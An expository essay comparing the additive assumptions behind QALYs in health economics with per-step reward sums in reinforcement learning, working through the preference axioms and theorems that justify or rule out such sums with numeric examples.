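# When summing per-step rewards is a valid model of what people value over time

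## What it means to add up value over time

Adding up value over time means scoring a whole course of events by giving each stretch a number and summing the numbers. Health economists do this when they count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to compare medical treatments. Researchers also do it when they define a program's goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Both fields use the same formula, whose central assumption is that the worth of a year or step does not depend on those around it.

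### A QALY calculation

A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight. On the scale that Whitehead and Ali (2010), in *Health outcomes in economic evaluation*, describe, full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, and a state that people consider worse than death has a negative weight. Take a patient who will live ten more years, four of them at 0.8 and then six at 0.5. Economists call this sequence of health states a health profile. Its value is

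4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 QALYs.

One way to measure the weights is the time trade-off, which offers a person a choice between ten years in an impaired health state and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person has no preference. If that length is eight years, the impaired state gets a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. Dividing by ten is valid only if ten years in the state are worth ten times as much as one year in it, so the weight already depends on adding up value over time. Whitehead and Ali list this proportionality among the assumptions of the QALY, along with the assumption that a health state has the same value wherever it falls in the sequence.

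The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses these totals to advise the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. Its manual also calls for discounting, which means giving later years less weight, at a rate of 3.5% a year. If the first year counts in full, the second counts for 1/1.035 of its value, the third for 1/1.035², and so on, and the total for the profile above falls from 6.2 to about 5.4 QALYs. Suppose that without treatment the patient would spend all ten years at 0.5. The treatment adds 0.3 in each of the first four years, which comes to 1.14 QALYs after discounting. Under the manual, analysts value a QALY at £25,000 and at £35,000, so the gain is worth roughly £28,500 to £39,900. A drug that achieved this gain would look like good value at an extra £20,000 but not at an extra £60,000. NICE can therefore judge a drug to be poor value even when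 it works. Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*, reports that in draft guidance of September 2026 NICE turned down a twice-yearly injection as poor value, while accepting that it lowers the risk of HIV more than existing preventive pills do.

### An agent's return

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the same calculation. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and everything else is its environment. A state describes the situation at one moment. At every step the agent takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a single number for that step. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action available in that state.

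Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a loading bay to an office. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for delivering the parcel. The trip through the lobby takes three steps, with rewards of −1, −1 and 9 (the last is 10 minus 1), which add up to a return of 7. The trip through the service corridor takes five steps, and its return is 5. But the lobby is crowded, and on one trip in four the robot bumps into somebody on the second step and loses another 12 points.

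That makes the lobby a gamble, meaning an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities. The standard way to value a gamble is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The lobby yields 7 three times in four and −5 one time in four, so its expected return is 0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 5 = 4, which is less than the corridor's certain 5. This calculation adds over possible outcomes and also over time. Somebody can accept the first addition and reject the second, because expected utility only needs a value for each complete trajectory and doesn't specify how to calculate it.

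Agents usually also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.81. This reverses the ranking of the routes, since the lobby now has an expected value of 2.69 and the corridor 2.47. A designer who chose 0.9 to make the mathematics easier has therefore also made the agent prefer the lobby.

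The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the formal conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true, without affirming or rejecting it. Some intelligible preferences fail these conditions.

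### Two versions of the sum

Write q for a health profile over T periods, with q1 for the health state in the first period, q2 for the second, and so on. The more permissive version is the time-indexed sum:

U(q) = V1(q1) + V2(q2) + ... + VT(qT)

Each period has its own scale, V1, V2 and so on, for turning states into value. A bad knee that rules out running can cost a great deal at 25 and next to nothing at 85. The stricter version is the fixed-reward sum:

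U(q) = V(q1) + δV(q2) + δ²V(q3) + ... + δ^(T−1)V(qT)

Here the same scale V applies to every period, and δ is a constant discount factor. The bad knee must now be equally bad, compared with other states, at every age. The weight of a period must also fall by the same proportion with each period of delay. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a year of life a decade from now has about 71% of the weight of this year, and a year two decades from now has about 71% of that.

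Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, treat the time-indexed version as the essential idea of the QALY, and note that one further condition on preferences leads from it to the fixed-reward version. The distinction matters when reading evidence, because plenty of data show that people do not discount at a constant rate, and this counts against only the fixed-reward version. For an agent, a designer can easily remove the difference by including the date in the state, which lets the reward vary with the date.

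In both versions, the value of one period cannot depend on what happens in another. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) illustrates this with dinner. If values add up over time, a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. The overall pattern cannot matter either. Reversing the earlier ten-year health profile, so that six years at 0.5 come before four years at 0.8, leaves the undiscounted total at 6.2. With discounting, the patient who recovers gets 5.2 QALYs and the patient who declines gets 5.4, so the only preference about order that the formula allows is a mild one for getting worse.

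### Why people add anyway

Summing greatly reduces the number of values an economist has to measure. Four possible health states over ten yearly periods give 4¹⁰ different profiles, a little over a million, which is too many to value directly. With a time-indexed sum, she needs 40 numbers, one for each state in each year. With a fixed-reward sum, she needs only four quality weights and a discount factor. Whitehead and Ali describe a rival measure, the healthy-years equivalent, which aims to capture a person's preferences over a whole course of health. Health economists have acknowledged that it is better in principle but judged it unworkable in practice, because respondents would have to value so many combinations of states and durations.

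Adding up rewards also lets an agent plan one step at a time. The return from any step onward equals the reward for that step plus the discount factor times the return from the next step onward. So a planner can start at the last step, find the best action in each state, use the resulting values to find the best actions one step earlier, and work back to the first step. The reward the robot has already collected on its way to a junction is the same for every route onward, so it doesn't affect the decision. With three actions available at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 action sequences to compare. If the robot can be in twenty different states, working backward takes 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 evaluations, provided the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

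### Two cases where a sum looks doubtful

If every day of a beach vacation is equally pleasant and worth 1, one week is worth 7 and two weeks are worth 14. In his talk *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, the psychologist Kahneman (2010) distinguishes the "experiencing self", which lives through the moments, from the "remembering self", which keeps the story afterwards. According to The Singju Post's transcript, two weeks at the same beach are twice as good as one for the experiencing self but barely better for the remembering self, because the second week adds no new memories.

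A defender of the sum can reply that if the guest is getting bored, day twelve is a different state from day two and can have a lower value. That is fair, but the state must then include how many similar days came before. With enough history in the state, a sum can fit almost any preference. Bowling and colleagues point out that per-step rewards can represent the preferences of anyone who obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, as long as each reward may depend on the entire history up to that step. But adding then loses most of its advantages, because nobody can value a step separately from everything that came before it.

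The other case is a project abandoned near the end. A town spends nine months on a footbridge that needs ten, then gives up. If each month of sound work earns 2 points, the abandoned bridge scores 18 and a finished one would have scored 20, but few people would consider the unfinished bridge nine tenths as valuable. When the bridge is scored from monthly work logs, most of its value is an interaction, meaning that it comes from the combination of steps and isn't contained in any single month's log.

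This case is simpler to fix than the holiday. If each month of labor scores −1 and completion scores 30, the finished bridge totals 20 and the abandoned one totals −9. Rewarding an agent only when it reaches a goal is common practice, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a standard way to express a goal. The fix works because the final state shows whether the bridge is standing. A reward at the end does not help when the final state doesn't show what happened earlier.

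### Three separate questions

People who disagree about whether value adds up over time are often answering different questions.

Whether a sum describes how people choose is an empirical question. Frederick and colleagues recount that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the discounted sum to economics in 1937, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum. Economists adopted the formula almost immediately, but researchers have since tested nearly every assumption behind it and found each one false in at least some situations. The answer can also differ between a group and its members. Bleichrodt and Filko found that additive QALYs fit their subjects' pooled answers much better than they fit many of the subjects individually, so the model may be good enough for setting a national health budget but not for advising one patient.

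Experiments on choices cannot by themselves settle whether a sum describes what is good for people. The holidaymaker who sees little point in a second week may be overlooking seven days she would enjoy, or she may value a varied life and be right to go home. Samuelson also denied that the formula had any connection with welfare, though economists went on to use it as a standard for public policy. Bleichrodt and Filko see no reason why people ought to have additive preferences.

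A sum can lead to good decisions even if it is false as psychology and incomplete as ethics. NICE takes roughly this approach. In its manual, it recommends QALYs as the general measure of health benefit, states the underlying assumption that health states are independent of one another, and asks for evidence when that assumption is inappropriate in a particular case. For an agent, errors in the sum matter when they change its choices. Suppose the corridor is truly worth 5 and the lobby 4, and that a summed reward misjudges each route by at most 0.4. The robot still takes the corridor. If the errors can reach 0.6, it may take the lobby and lose 1 point of true value. Researchers call this loss the regret of the policy, and it depends on which options the errors affect as well as how large the errors are.

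## Preference conditions that justify adding health over time

Economists cannot directly observe whether a patient's values add up over time, but they can observe the patient's choices. The theory behind QALYs therefore relies on preference conditions, which are rules that a person's choices either follow or break. Theorems connect these conditions to formulas for what the person values. A condition is necessary for an additive formula if everyone with additive values satisfies it, so a clear violation is evidence against that formula. It is sufficient if an additive formula describes everyone who satisfies it. Some well-known conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a person can satisfy one of them and still not have additive values.

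The theorems all assume that people can rank any two options without circular preferences, that a tiny change in health never changes their preferences abruptly, and that health in every period matters to them. Health states must also vary finely enough for an interviewer to adjust one option until a person is indifferent between it and another.

### Comparing profiles without risk

The weakest condition, preferential independence, applies to health profiles that a person would get for certain. It holds if the ranking of two profiles never depends on the level of health in periods where they are identical. Suppose two treatments lead to different health this year and next but to the same health from then on. A person who prefers the first treatment when the later years are good must also prefer it when they are bad.

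Bleichrodt and Gafni (1996), in *Time preference, the discounted utility model and health*, describe someone who breaks this rule for understandable reasons. She prefers (mediocre, good, good) to (good, mediocre, good) because she wants to get the mediocre period over with. But when the third period is poor instead of good in both profiles, she prefers (good, mediocre, poor) to (mediocre, good, poor), because she finds poor health easier to cope with after a gradual decline. In a sum, the third period adds the same amount to both profiles, so it cannot change their ranking.

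The condition has the same form as the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two bets should not depend on outcomes the bets share. The usual defense of that principle is that only one outcome of a bet happens, and the outcomes that don't happen shouldn't affect the value of the one that does. Bleichrodt and Gafni point out that this defense fails for time, because the patient lives through both the mediocre period and the poor one.

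Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if there are at least three periods and the condition holds for every group of them, some sum of per-period values ranks all risk-free profiles correctly. With two periods the condition is too weak for this, since it requires only that the ranking of states in one period not depend on the state in the other. In *QALYs and HYEs* (1995), Bleichrodt applies Debreu's theorem to health and expects the condition to hold best when an illness is brief or mild, but analysts have typically used QALYs for severe and chronic illness.

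Even if we know exactly how a person ranks health profiles that involve no risk, we can't tell whether they add or multiply the values of different periods. A product of positive numbers ranks options in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, so both formulas can produce the same ranking. To distinguish them, we also need to know how the person ranks gambles over health profiles.

### Gambles over some of the periods

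Utility independence extends preferential independence to gambles. It holds if the preference between two gambles that share the same certain health states in some periods does not depend on what those states are. *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2011) treats preferential independence as the special case without risk.

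Bleichrodt and Filko give an example with three periods, in which a coin toss decides which profile a person gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | good, good, poor | poor, fair, poor |
| Steady option | fair, good, poor | fair, fair, poor |

Suppose she is indifferent, and the third period then changes from poor to good health in all four profiles. Utility independence requires her to stay indifferent, but she might not, because the steady option now includes no time in poor health, whereas before the change some poor health was unavoidable.

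Utility independence narrows the formula down to two candidates. The values of the periods either add up or multiply:

U(q) = V1(q1) × V2(q2) × ... × VT(qT)

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out this result in 1976 for people who maximize expected utility. *Multiattribute Utility Theory without Expected Utility Foundations* (Miyamoto and Wakker, 1996) extended it to theories that allow for the main ways people depart from expected utility.

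Consider a person who values a sequence of health states by multiplying the values of its periods, with good health worth 1, fair health 0.8 and poor health 0.55. Over the first two periods, the risky option yields 1 × 1 = 1 on heads and 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 on tails, an average of 0.72. The steady option yields 0.8 and 0.64, which also average 0.72. A third period multiplies both averages by 0.55 if it is spent in poor health and by 1 if it is spent in good health, so she is indifferent in both cases, as utility independence requires. Yet no sum of per-period values represents her preferences, because moving from fair to good health in the first period is worth 0.2 to her if the second period is good but only 0.11 if it is poor.

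### A two-period example that no sum fits

Additive independence is stronger. It requires preferences between gambles to depend only on the chances of each health state in each period, not on how those states combine into whole lives.

Suppose a person has two periods of twenty years ahead of her, each either good (G) or bad (B), and her utilities are

U(GG) = 1, U(GB) = U(BG) = 0.6, U(BB) = 0.

One treatment amounts to a fair coin toss between GG and BB, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Another amounts to a fair coin toss between GB and BG, with an expected utility of 0.6, so she prefers it. But both treatments give her a 50% chance of good health in each period, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them.

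No choice of weights can fix this failure. In any time-indexed sum, U(GG) + U(BB) must equal U(GB) + U(BG), because both come to V1(G) + V1(B) + V2(G) + V2(B). Here the first total is 1 and the second is 1.2. The difference of −0.2 is the interaction between the periods. A good period adds 0.6 when the other period is bad, but only 0.4 when the other is good.

Bleichrodt and Gafni use almost the same pair of treatments and suggest that people might prefer either one rather than be indifferent. Some would take the all-or-nothing treatment because only it offers a chance of good health for the rest of their lives. Others would want the guarantee of twenty good years. Bleichrodt expects most people to prefer the guarantee. Someone who prefers the all-or-nothing treatment might have U(GB) = U(BG) = 0.4, which makes the interaction +0.2.

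A sum still ranks this person's health profiles correctly when there is no risk. With one point per good period, GG scores 2, GB and BG score 1 and BB scores 0, which matches her preferences. One could therefore say that her health does add up and she is merely cautious about the total. We can't tell from these four scores whether that is the better description. It hardly matters for choosing a treatment, because an analyst who maximizes the expected sum would be indifferent between two treatments when she is not.

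Additive independence is also sufficient for a sum if people maximize expected utility, as Peter Fishburn proved in 1965. Bleichrodt sketches the argument for two periods. Pick a reference state b and set U(b, b) = 0. For any states q1 and q2, a coin toss between (q1, q2) and (b, b) gives the same chances in each period as a coin toss between (q1, b) and (b, q2). Indifference between them means that

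½U(q1, q2) = ½U(q1, b) + ½U(b, q2).

Let V1(q1) = U(q1, b) and V2(q2) = U(b, q2). Doubling both sides gives U(q1, q2) = V1(q1) + V2(q2). For a longer life, we treat everything after the first period as one block and then split that block in the same way.

A product does fit the example. Utilities have no natural zero, so subtracting 1.8 from all four does not change any choice. The utility of BB becomes −1.8, that of GB and BG becomes −1.2, and that of GG becomes −0.8. Each good period now multiplies the utility by two thirds. If the pattern continued, a third good period would add about 0.27, compared with 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

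Bleichrodt proposes this multiplicative model as a compromise between QALYs and the healthy-years equivalent, a rival measure that values whole profiles. The model needs little extra measurement. For each period, the interviewer describes a life in which only that period is good, then asks what chance of the best life, with the worst life as the alternative, would be equally good. The values add if the answers sum to 1 and multiply otherwise. Here both answers are 0.6, which sum to 1.2, so the values multiply.

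However, if utility is a product of per-period multipliers and one multiplier changes sign, better health in the other periods starts to count as worse. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either such reversals occur or the additive form must hold.

### Generalized marginality

Additive independence assumes that people weight outcomes by their probabilities, but in practice they tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to those in the middle range.

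Suppose a person's values for health are additive over time, with each good period worth 0.5 and each bad one worth 0, but in a coin toss she gives the better outcome a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. She values a toss between two good periods (GG) and two bad ones (BB) at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. She values a toss between GB and BG at 0.5, because both outcomes are worth 0.5. This difference violates additive independence, so an economist who trusted the test would wrongly conclude that her values for health are not additive.

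Bleichrodt and Quiggin (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs under a General Rank Dependent Utility Model*, solve this problem with a condition that works for any such weights. They build on rank-dependent theories, in which the weight of an outcome can depend on whether it is the better or the worse one. The value of a gamble between a better profile q and a worse profile r is

πU(q) + (1 − π)U(r),

where π is the decision weight of the better profile. Expected utility is the special case in which π equals the probability.

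Generalized marginality applies to pairs of gambles decided by the same coin, which may be biased. In one period, both gambles give state v on heads and state w on tails. In another period, the first gives a on heads and b on tails, while the second gives c on heads and d on tails. The gambles are identical in all other periods. If a person is indifferent between the gambles, she must stay indifferent when any other states x and y replace v and w in both.

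The risky and steady options from the table show how demanding generalized marginality is. Both give good health in the second period on heads and fair health on tails. If these become poor and very poor health, the risky option gives (good, poor, poor) on heads and (poor, very poor, poor) on tails, while the steady option gives (fair, poor, poor) on heads and (fair, very poor, poor) on tails. The condition requires a person who was indifferent between the original options to be indifferent between the new ones. But, as Bleichrodt and Filko note, she may prefer the risky option because only that option offers some time in good health.

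Anyone with a time-indexed sum must nevertheless obey the condition. The proof takes three steps, and the table's example is enough to follow it. First, write out the indifference between the two options:

π[V1(good) + V2(good) + V3(poor)] + (1 − π)[V1(poor) + V2(fair) + V3(poor)]
= π[V1(fair) + V2(good) + V3(poor)] + (1 − π)[V1(fair) + V2(fair) + V3(poor)]

Next, cancel what the two sides share. The terms for the second and third periods are the same on both sides, which leaves

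πV1(good) + (1 − π)V1(poor) = V1(fair).

This equation no longer contains any second-period terms. Adding πV2(poor) + (1 − π)V2(very poor) + V3(poor) to both sides shows that the two changed options also have equal value. The general proof uses a, b, c and d in place of the named states. It requires only that π stay the same, which it does here because heads always brings the better profile.

Bleichrodt and Quiggin also prove the harder direction, that generalized marginality is sufficient for the time-indexed sum. The condition implies utility independence, which leaves only a sum or a product, and a product breaks the condition. The multiplicative person from before, who was indifferent between the risky and steady options, shows why. She values good health at 1, fair health at 0.8 and poor health at 0.55. Let very poor health be worth 0.2, and leave out the third period, which multiplies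 everything equally. The change gives both options poor health on heads and very poor health on tails. The risky option is then worth 0.55 or 0.11, an average of 0.33, and the steady option 0.44 or 0.16, an average of 0.30, so she now prefers the risky option. The change cuts the value of each option by 45% on heads but by 75% on tails, so heads, where the risky option does better, counts for relatively more.

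Miyamoto and Wakker's theorem implies that a person who satisfies utility independence but violates generalized marginality has a multiplicative utility. Testing both conditions is useful because the analyst can still use a multiplicative formula if generalized marginality, the stronger condition, fails but utility independence holds.

The sufficiency proof relies on health states that vary finely. Experimenters find it easier to use a few states and adjust the probabilities. Bleichrodt and Filko leave open whether the theorem still holds when only the probabilities can vary finely.

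### Liking improvement

A preference for getting better over getting worse rules out some ways of summing value over time, but not all. Suppose U(GG) is still 1 and U(BB) still 0, but U(BG) = 0.6 and U(GB) = 0.4, so the person prefers to improve. A time-indexed sum fits her preferences exactly if good health is worth 0.4 in the first period and 0.6 in the second. She values a coin toss between GG and BB at 0.5, the same as one between GB and BG.

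Another person values every good period at 0.5 and gets an extra 0.1 from the improvement itself. For him, U(BG) = 0.6 and U(GB) = 0.5, which add up to 1.1, while U(GG) and U(BB) add up to 1. Because these totals differ, no sum of per-period values fits his utilities. Both people prefer BG to GB, so an economist can't tell them apart by that choice alone and has to compare the total for the two mixed lives with the total for the two uniform ones.

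Filko's *New and robust tests of QALYs when health varies over time* describes an experiment in which one group of respondents wanted the best years first and another wanted them last. Date-specific weights could fit either group's preferences. They could not fit those of the patient who wanted her mediocre period first if good health would follow but second if poor health would follow, because the order she prefers for two periods depends on her health in a third.

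### From date weights to a constant discount factor

Symmetry is the simplest of several further conditions that restrict how the periods may differ. It means that a person is indifferent between any two orderings of the same health states. Bleichrodt and Quiggin show that generalized marginality and symmetry together yield an undiscounted sum in which every period counts equally.

Stationarity yields a constant discount factor. It requires the trade-off between health in one period and health in the next to be the same wherever in life the two periods fall. Suppose a gain of 0.9 this year is as good as a gain of 1 next year, so next year has a weight of 0.9. By stationarity, a gain of 0.9 next year must be as good as a gain of 1 the year after. That year then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the one after it 0.729.

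In Bleichrodt and Gafni's theorem, this works because another condition has already given all periods the same scale V. That condition requires people to compare how much better one state is than another in a consistent way across periods. The theorem also assumes impatience, a preference for having the better of two states sooner, which keeps the discount factor from exceeding 1. Impatience rules out the preferences of the woman above, who valued good health at 0.4 early and 0.6 late.

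Stationarity requires that someone who is indifferent between one improvement now and a larger one after a delay remain indifferent when both are postponed by a year. Bleichrodt and Gafni see little reason to accept this condition. Experiments have also found violations, including those that *Time Preference for Health* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 2001) reports.

Without stationarity, however, a patient's preference between two programs can reverse as time passes, even if nothing unexpected happens. Bleichrodt and Gafni illustrate this with two programs that yield health benefits over three periods. Program A yields 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and program B yields 0.8, 0.4 and 0.61. Suppose a patient discounts by 10% for the first period of delay and by a further 4% for the second. At the start she slightly prefers B, by 1.697 to 1.695. After the first period, the second period is the present and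 the third is only one period away. A's remaining benefits are now worth 0.6 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.96 and B's are worth 0.4 + 0.61/1.1 = 0.95, so she would pay to switch to A.

The reversal occurs because her weights depend on delay, and delays shrink as time passes. Weights tied to specific ages do not cause it. For example, a parent who gives extra weight to being healthy while her children are young can keep the same weights and plan at every age.

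### The older conditions for constant health

The best-known justification of QALYs covers only patients whose health stays the same until death. A profile then consists of a health state Q and a number of years T, and its value is V(Q) × T. Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein derived this formula in 1980 from three conditions, assuming expected utility. The first is utility independence between health and length of life, which means, for example, that preferences between gambles over length of life do not depend on the health state. The second is a constant proportional trade-off, so that a person who would give up two years out of ten for full health would give up four out of twenty. The third is risk neutrality over life years, so that a person is indifferent between ten years for certain and a coin toss between five and fifteen.

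Later work made the first two conditions unnecessary. If a person is risk neutral over life years in every health state, utility rises in a straight line with T:

U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T

When no years are left, the health state cannot matter, so C(Q) must be the same for every state. Subtracting it leaves V(Q) × T. Bleichrodt and Quiggin recount this argument and adapt it to people with decision weights. Such a person might refuse the coin toss even though every year is worth the same to her. They therefore replace risk neutrality with the requirement that adding the same number of years to two lifespans does not change how strongly she prefers one to the other.

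The shorter argument also covers health states worse than death. The original conditions fail when such states are included, because a person's preferences over length of life then depend on her health state: she wants more years in a pleasant state and fewer in an unbearable one.

### Letting the past set the weight of the future

Morales Guerrero (2001), in *Individual evidence of independence in health profiles evaluation*, explains that mutual independence between periods requires that preferences about the future not depend on the past, and that preferences about the past not depend on the future. Guerrero and Herrero (2005), in *A semi-separable utility function for health profiles*, develop a model that needs only the first condition. In their earlier working paper, Guerrero and Herrero (1999) combine that condition with the assumption that nothing after death matters. The resulting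 formula closely resembles discounted QALYs, but its discount rates depend on past health.

A theorem by Bleichrodt and colleagues helps to explain this form. If preferences between gambles over the future do not depend on the past, utility has the structure

U(past, future) = g(past) + f(past) × V(future),

with f always positive. The past contributes its own value and also sets the weight of what follows. The two-period example fits easily. Let V be 1 for a good second period and 0 for a bad one. A good first period contributes 0.6 and gives the second a weight of 0.4, while a bad first period contributes nothing and gives the second a weight of 0.6. This reproduces all four utilities.

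The model can also accommodate the patient who copes better after a gradual decline, because it lets the future affect how she ranks different pasts. Bleichrodt and Filko consider it reasonably tractable but hard to test, because testing it requires comparing choices people make at different times. The model excludes some familiar preferences. If someone wants Thai food tonight because she ate Italian last night, and would otherwise have wanted Italian, her past has changed how she ranks the possible futures. This violates even the weaker condition, because a positive weight cannot change that ranking.

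## Preference conditions that justify a per-step reward for an agent

The health theorems compare lives with the same number of periods, but an agent's trajectories can have any length, and some steps end them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have therefore written separate preference conditions. These closely resemble the health conditions, but the best-known theorem based on them allows more than a plain sum.

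Testing Sutton's hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards requires a definition of a goal. Bowling and colleagues define it as a ranking of gambles over finite trajectories. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only determines which trajectories can happen. One policy is at least as good as another if, beyond some number of steps, the gamble it produces over trajectories always ranks at least as high. This lets the definition cover tasks with no fixed end. The ranking may belong to the agent or to a designer, who may observe things that the agent does not.

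### Four axioms and a reward that needs the whole past

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based expected utility on four axioms. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two gambles, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, never changes which one is better. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

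If preferences over trajectories obey all four axioms, every trajectory has a utility u, and the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected utility. Write h·t for a trajectory h followed by one more step t, and give the empty trajectory, which has no steps, a utility of 0. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards always add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. But the reward depends on h. Take the person from the previous section for whom two good periods (GG) are worth 1, one good and one bad (GB or BG) 0.6, and two bad ones (BB) 0. Suppose that a single good period with nothing after it is worth 0.6 to her and a single bad one 0. A good second period then earns 0.4 after a good first period and 0.6 after a bad one, so that period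 alone doesn't determine its reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past, which may be too much for any limited agent. They therefore look for conditions under which a Markov reward, computed from the latest step alone, is enough.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects to starting from preferences over trajectories, because people often judge a course of events partly by what could have happened instead. A climber who got down safely may think worse of the trip on learning that the rope was nearly severed, although the descent itself was the same. For that climber, the value of a trajectory depends on the gamble it came from, and independence can fail. Pitis instead applies the axioms to the prospect of following a policy from a given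 state, which includes all the ways things could turn out.

### The fifth axiom

Choices between gambles can show how much better one trajectory is than another. If trajectory A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so a fair coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. A biased coin can similarly express that one difference is two thirds of another.

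Bowling and colleagues use this to state an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures h and k, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference between them to change by a factor γ(t), which may depend on the step but not on the futures:

u(t·h) − u(t·k) = γ(t) × [u(h) − u(k)]

The factor γ(t) must lie between 0 and 1. In terms of choices, a person must be indifferent between two gambles. The first yields t·h with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and k otherwise. The second yields t·k with the same probability and h otherwise. When γ(t) is 2/3, this probability is 60%.

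Together with the four standard axioms, this condition holds if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is a Markov reward. The proof is short. Let k be the empty trajectory, so that u(k) = 0 and u(t·k) is just the utility of the single step t. Call that utility r(t), substitute it into the axiom's equation, and the formula follows. For the other direction, write out the formula for h and for k and subtract one from the other. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

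Applying the formula repeatedly to a trajectory with steps t1, t2 and t3 gives

r(t1) + γ(t1)r(t2) + γ(t1)γ(t2)r(t3)

If γ is the same for every step, this is ordinary discounting, and if γ is always 1, it is a plain sum. A step with a γ of 0 acts as the end of the episode, because nothing after it counts toward the value.

### The two-period example again

No time-indexed sum fits the utilities of GG, GB, BG and BB. The new formula matches them exactly with r(G) = 0.6, γ(G) = 2/3, r(B) = 0 and γ(B) = 1:

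u(GG) = 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 1
u(GB) = 0.6 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.6
u(BG) = 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
u(BB) = 0 + 1 × 0 = 0

The formula succeeds for the same reason as the health model in which the past sets the weight of the future.

These numbers come from the person's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds γ for each step t by comparing the utility of t occurring twice in a row with the utility of t occurring once, using γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For a good period, this gives 1/0.6 − 1 = 2/3. For a bad period, the formula would divide 0 by 0, so we use a bad period followed by a good one instead. Since u(BG) and u(G) are both 0.6, γ(B) must be 1.

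For this person, the formula is equivalent to the multiplicative one in the previous section. Her utility stays below 1.8 however many good periods she has, and each good period closes a third of the remaining gap to 1.8. More generally, whenever r(t) equals a constant times 1 − γ(t), the fifth axiom's formula becomes a product of per-step multipliers.

Somebody who prefers the all-or-nothing treatment might have utilities of 1 for GG, 0.4 for GB and BG, and 0 for BB. If a bad period is worth nothing to him, γ(G) has to be 1.5, because 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1, but the axiom limits γ to at most 1. We can stay within that limit by giving good health a reward of 0 and treating bad periods as losses, with r(G) = 0, γ(G) = 1, r(B) = −0.6 and γ(B) = 2/3. The four lives then get 0, −0.6, −0.6 and −1, which are his utilities minus 1. The two versions differ only in how they compare lives of different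 lengths. An extra good period at the end of a life is a gain in the first version but adds nothing in the second, so we cannot tell from his choices among two-period lives which version is right.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Bowling and colleagues built on Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, who had added a different fifth axiom to the usual four. Memorylessness requires that putting the same past in front of two gambles over the future never changes which gamble is better. It yields

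u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. The reason is that two sets of utilities that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero point and their scale. Placing t in front of every future leaves the ranking alone, so it can only shift the zero, by r(t), and stretch or shrink the scale, by m(t). A designer now has to specify two numbers for each step instead of one number for each trajectory. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom without the ceiling on γ.

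To get an undiscounted sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose there are two options, each a coin flip. In both, heads leads to the same past, followed by a future that can differ between the options, and tails leads to something unrelated. Additivity requires that replacing the shared past with another never changes which option is better. If one past made the future count for more than another did, swapping them would change how much heads matters relative to tails, and the preference could flip.

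The proof that every multiplier must be 1 starts from two equally good gambles: a fair coin toss between a future h and nothing, and a fair coin toss between nothing and h. If step t is added before the heads outcome in both, additivity implies that a toss between t·h and nothing is as good as a toss between t and h. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) isn't 0. The person in the two-period example violates additivity, because she values a toss between GG and nothing at 0.5 but a toss that gives G either way at 0.6.

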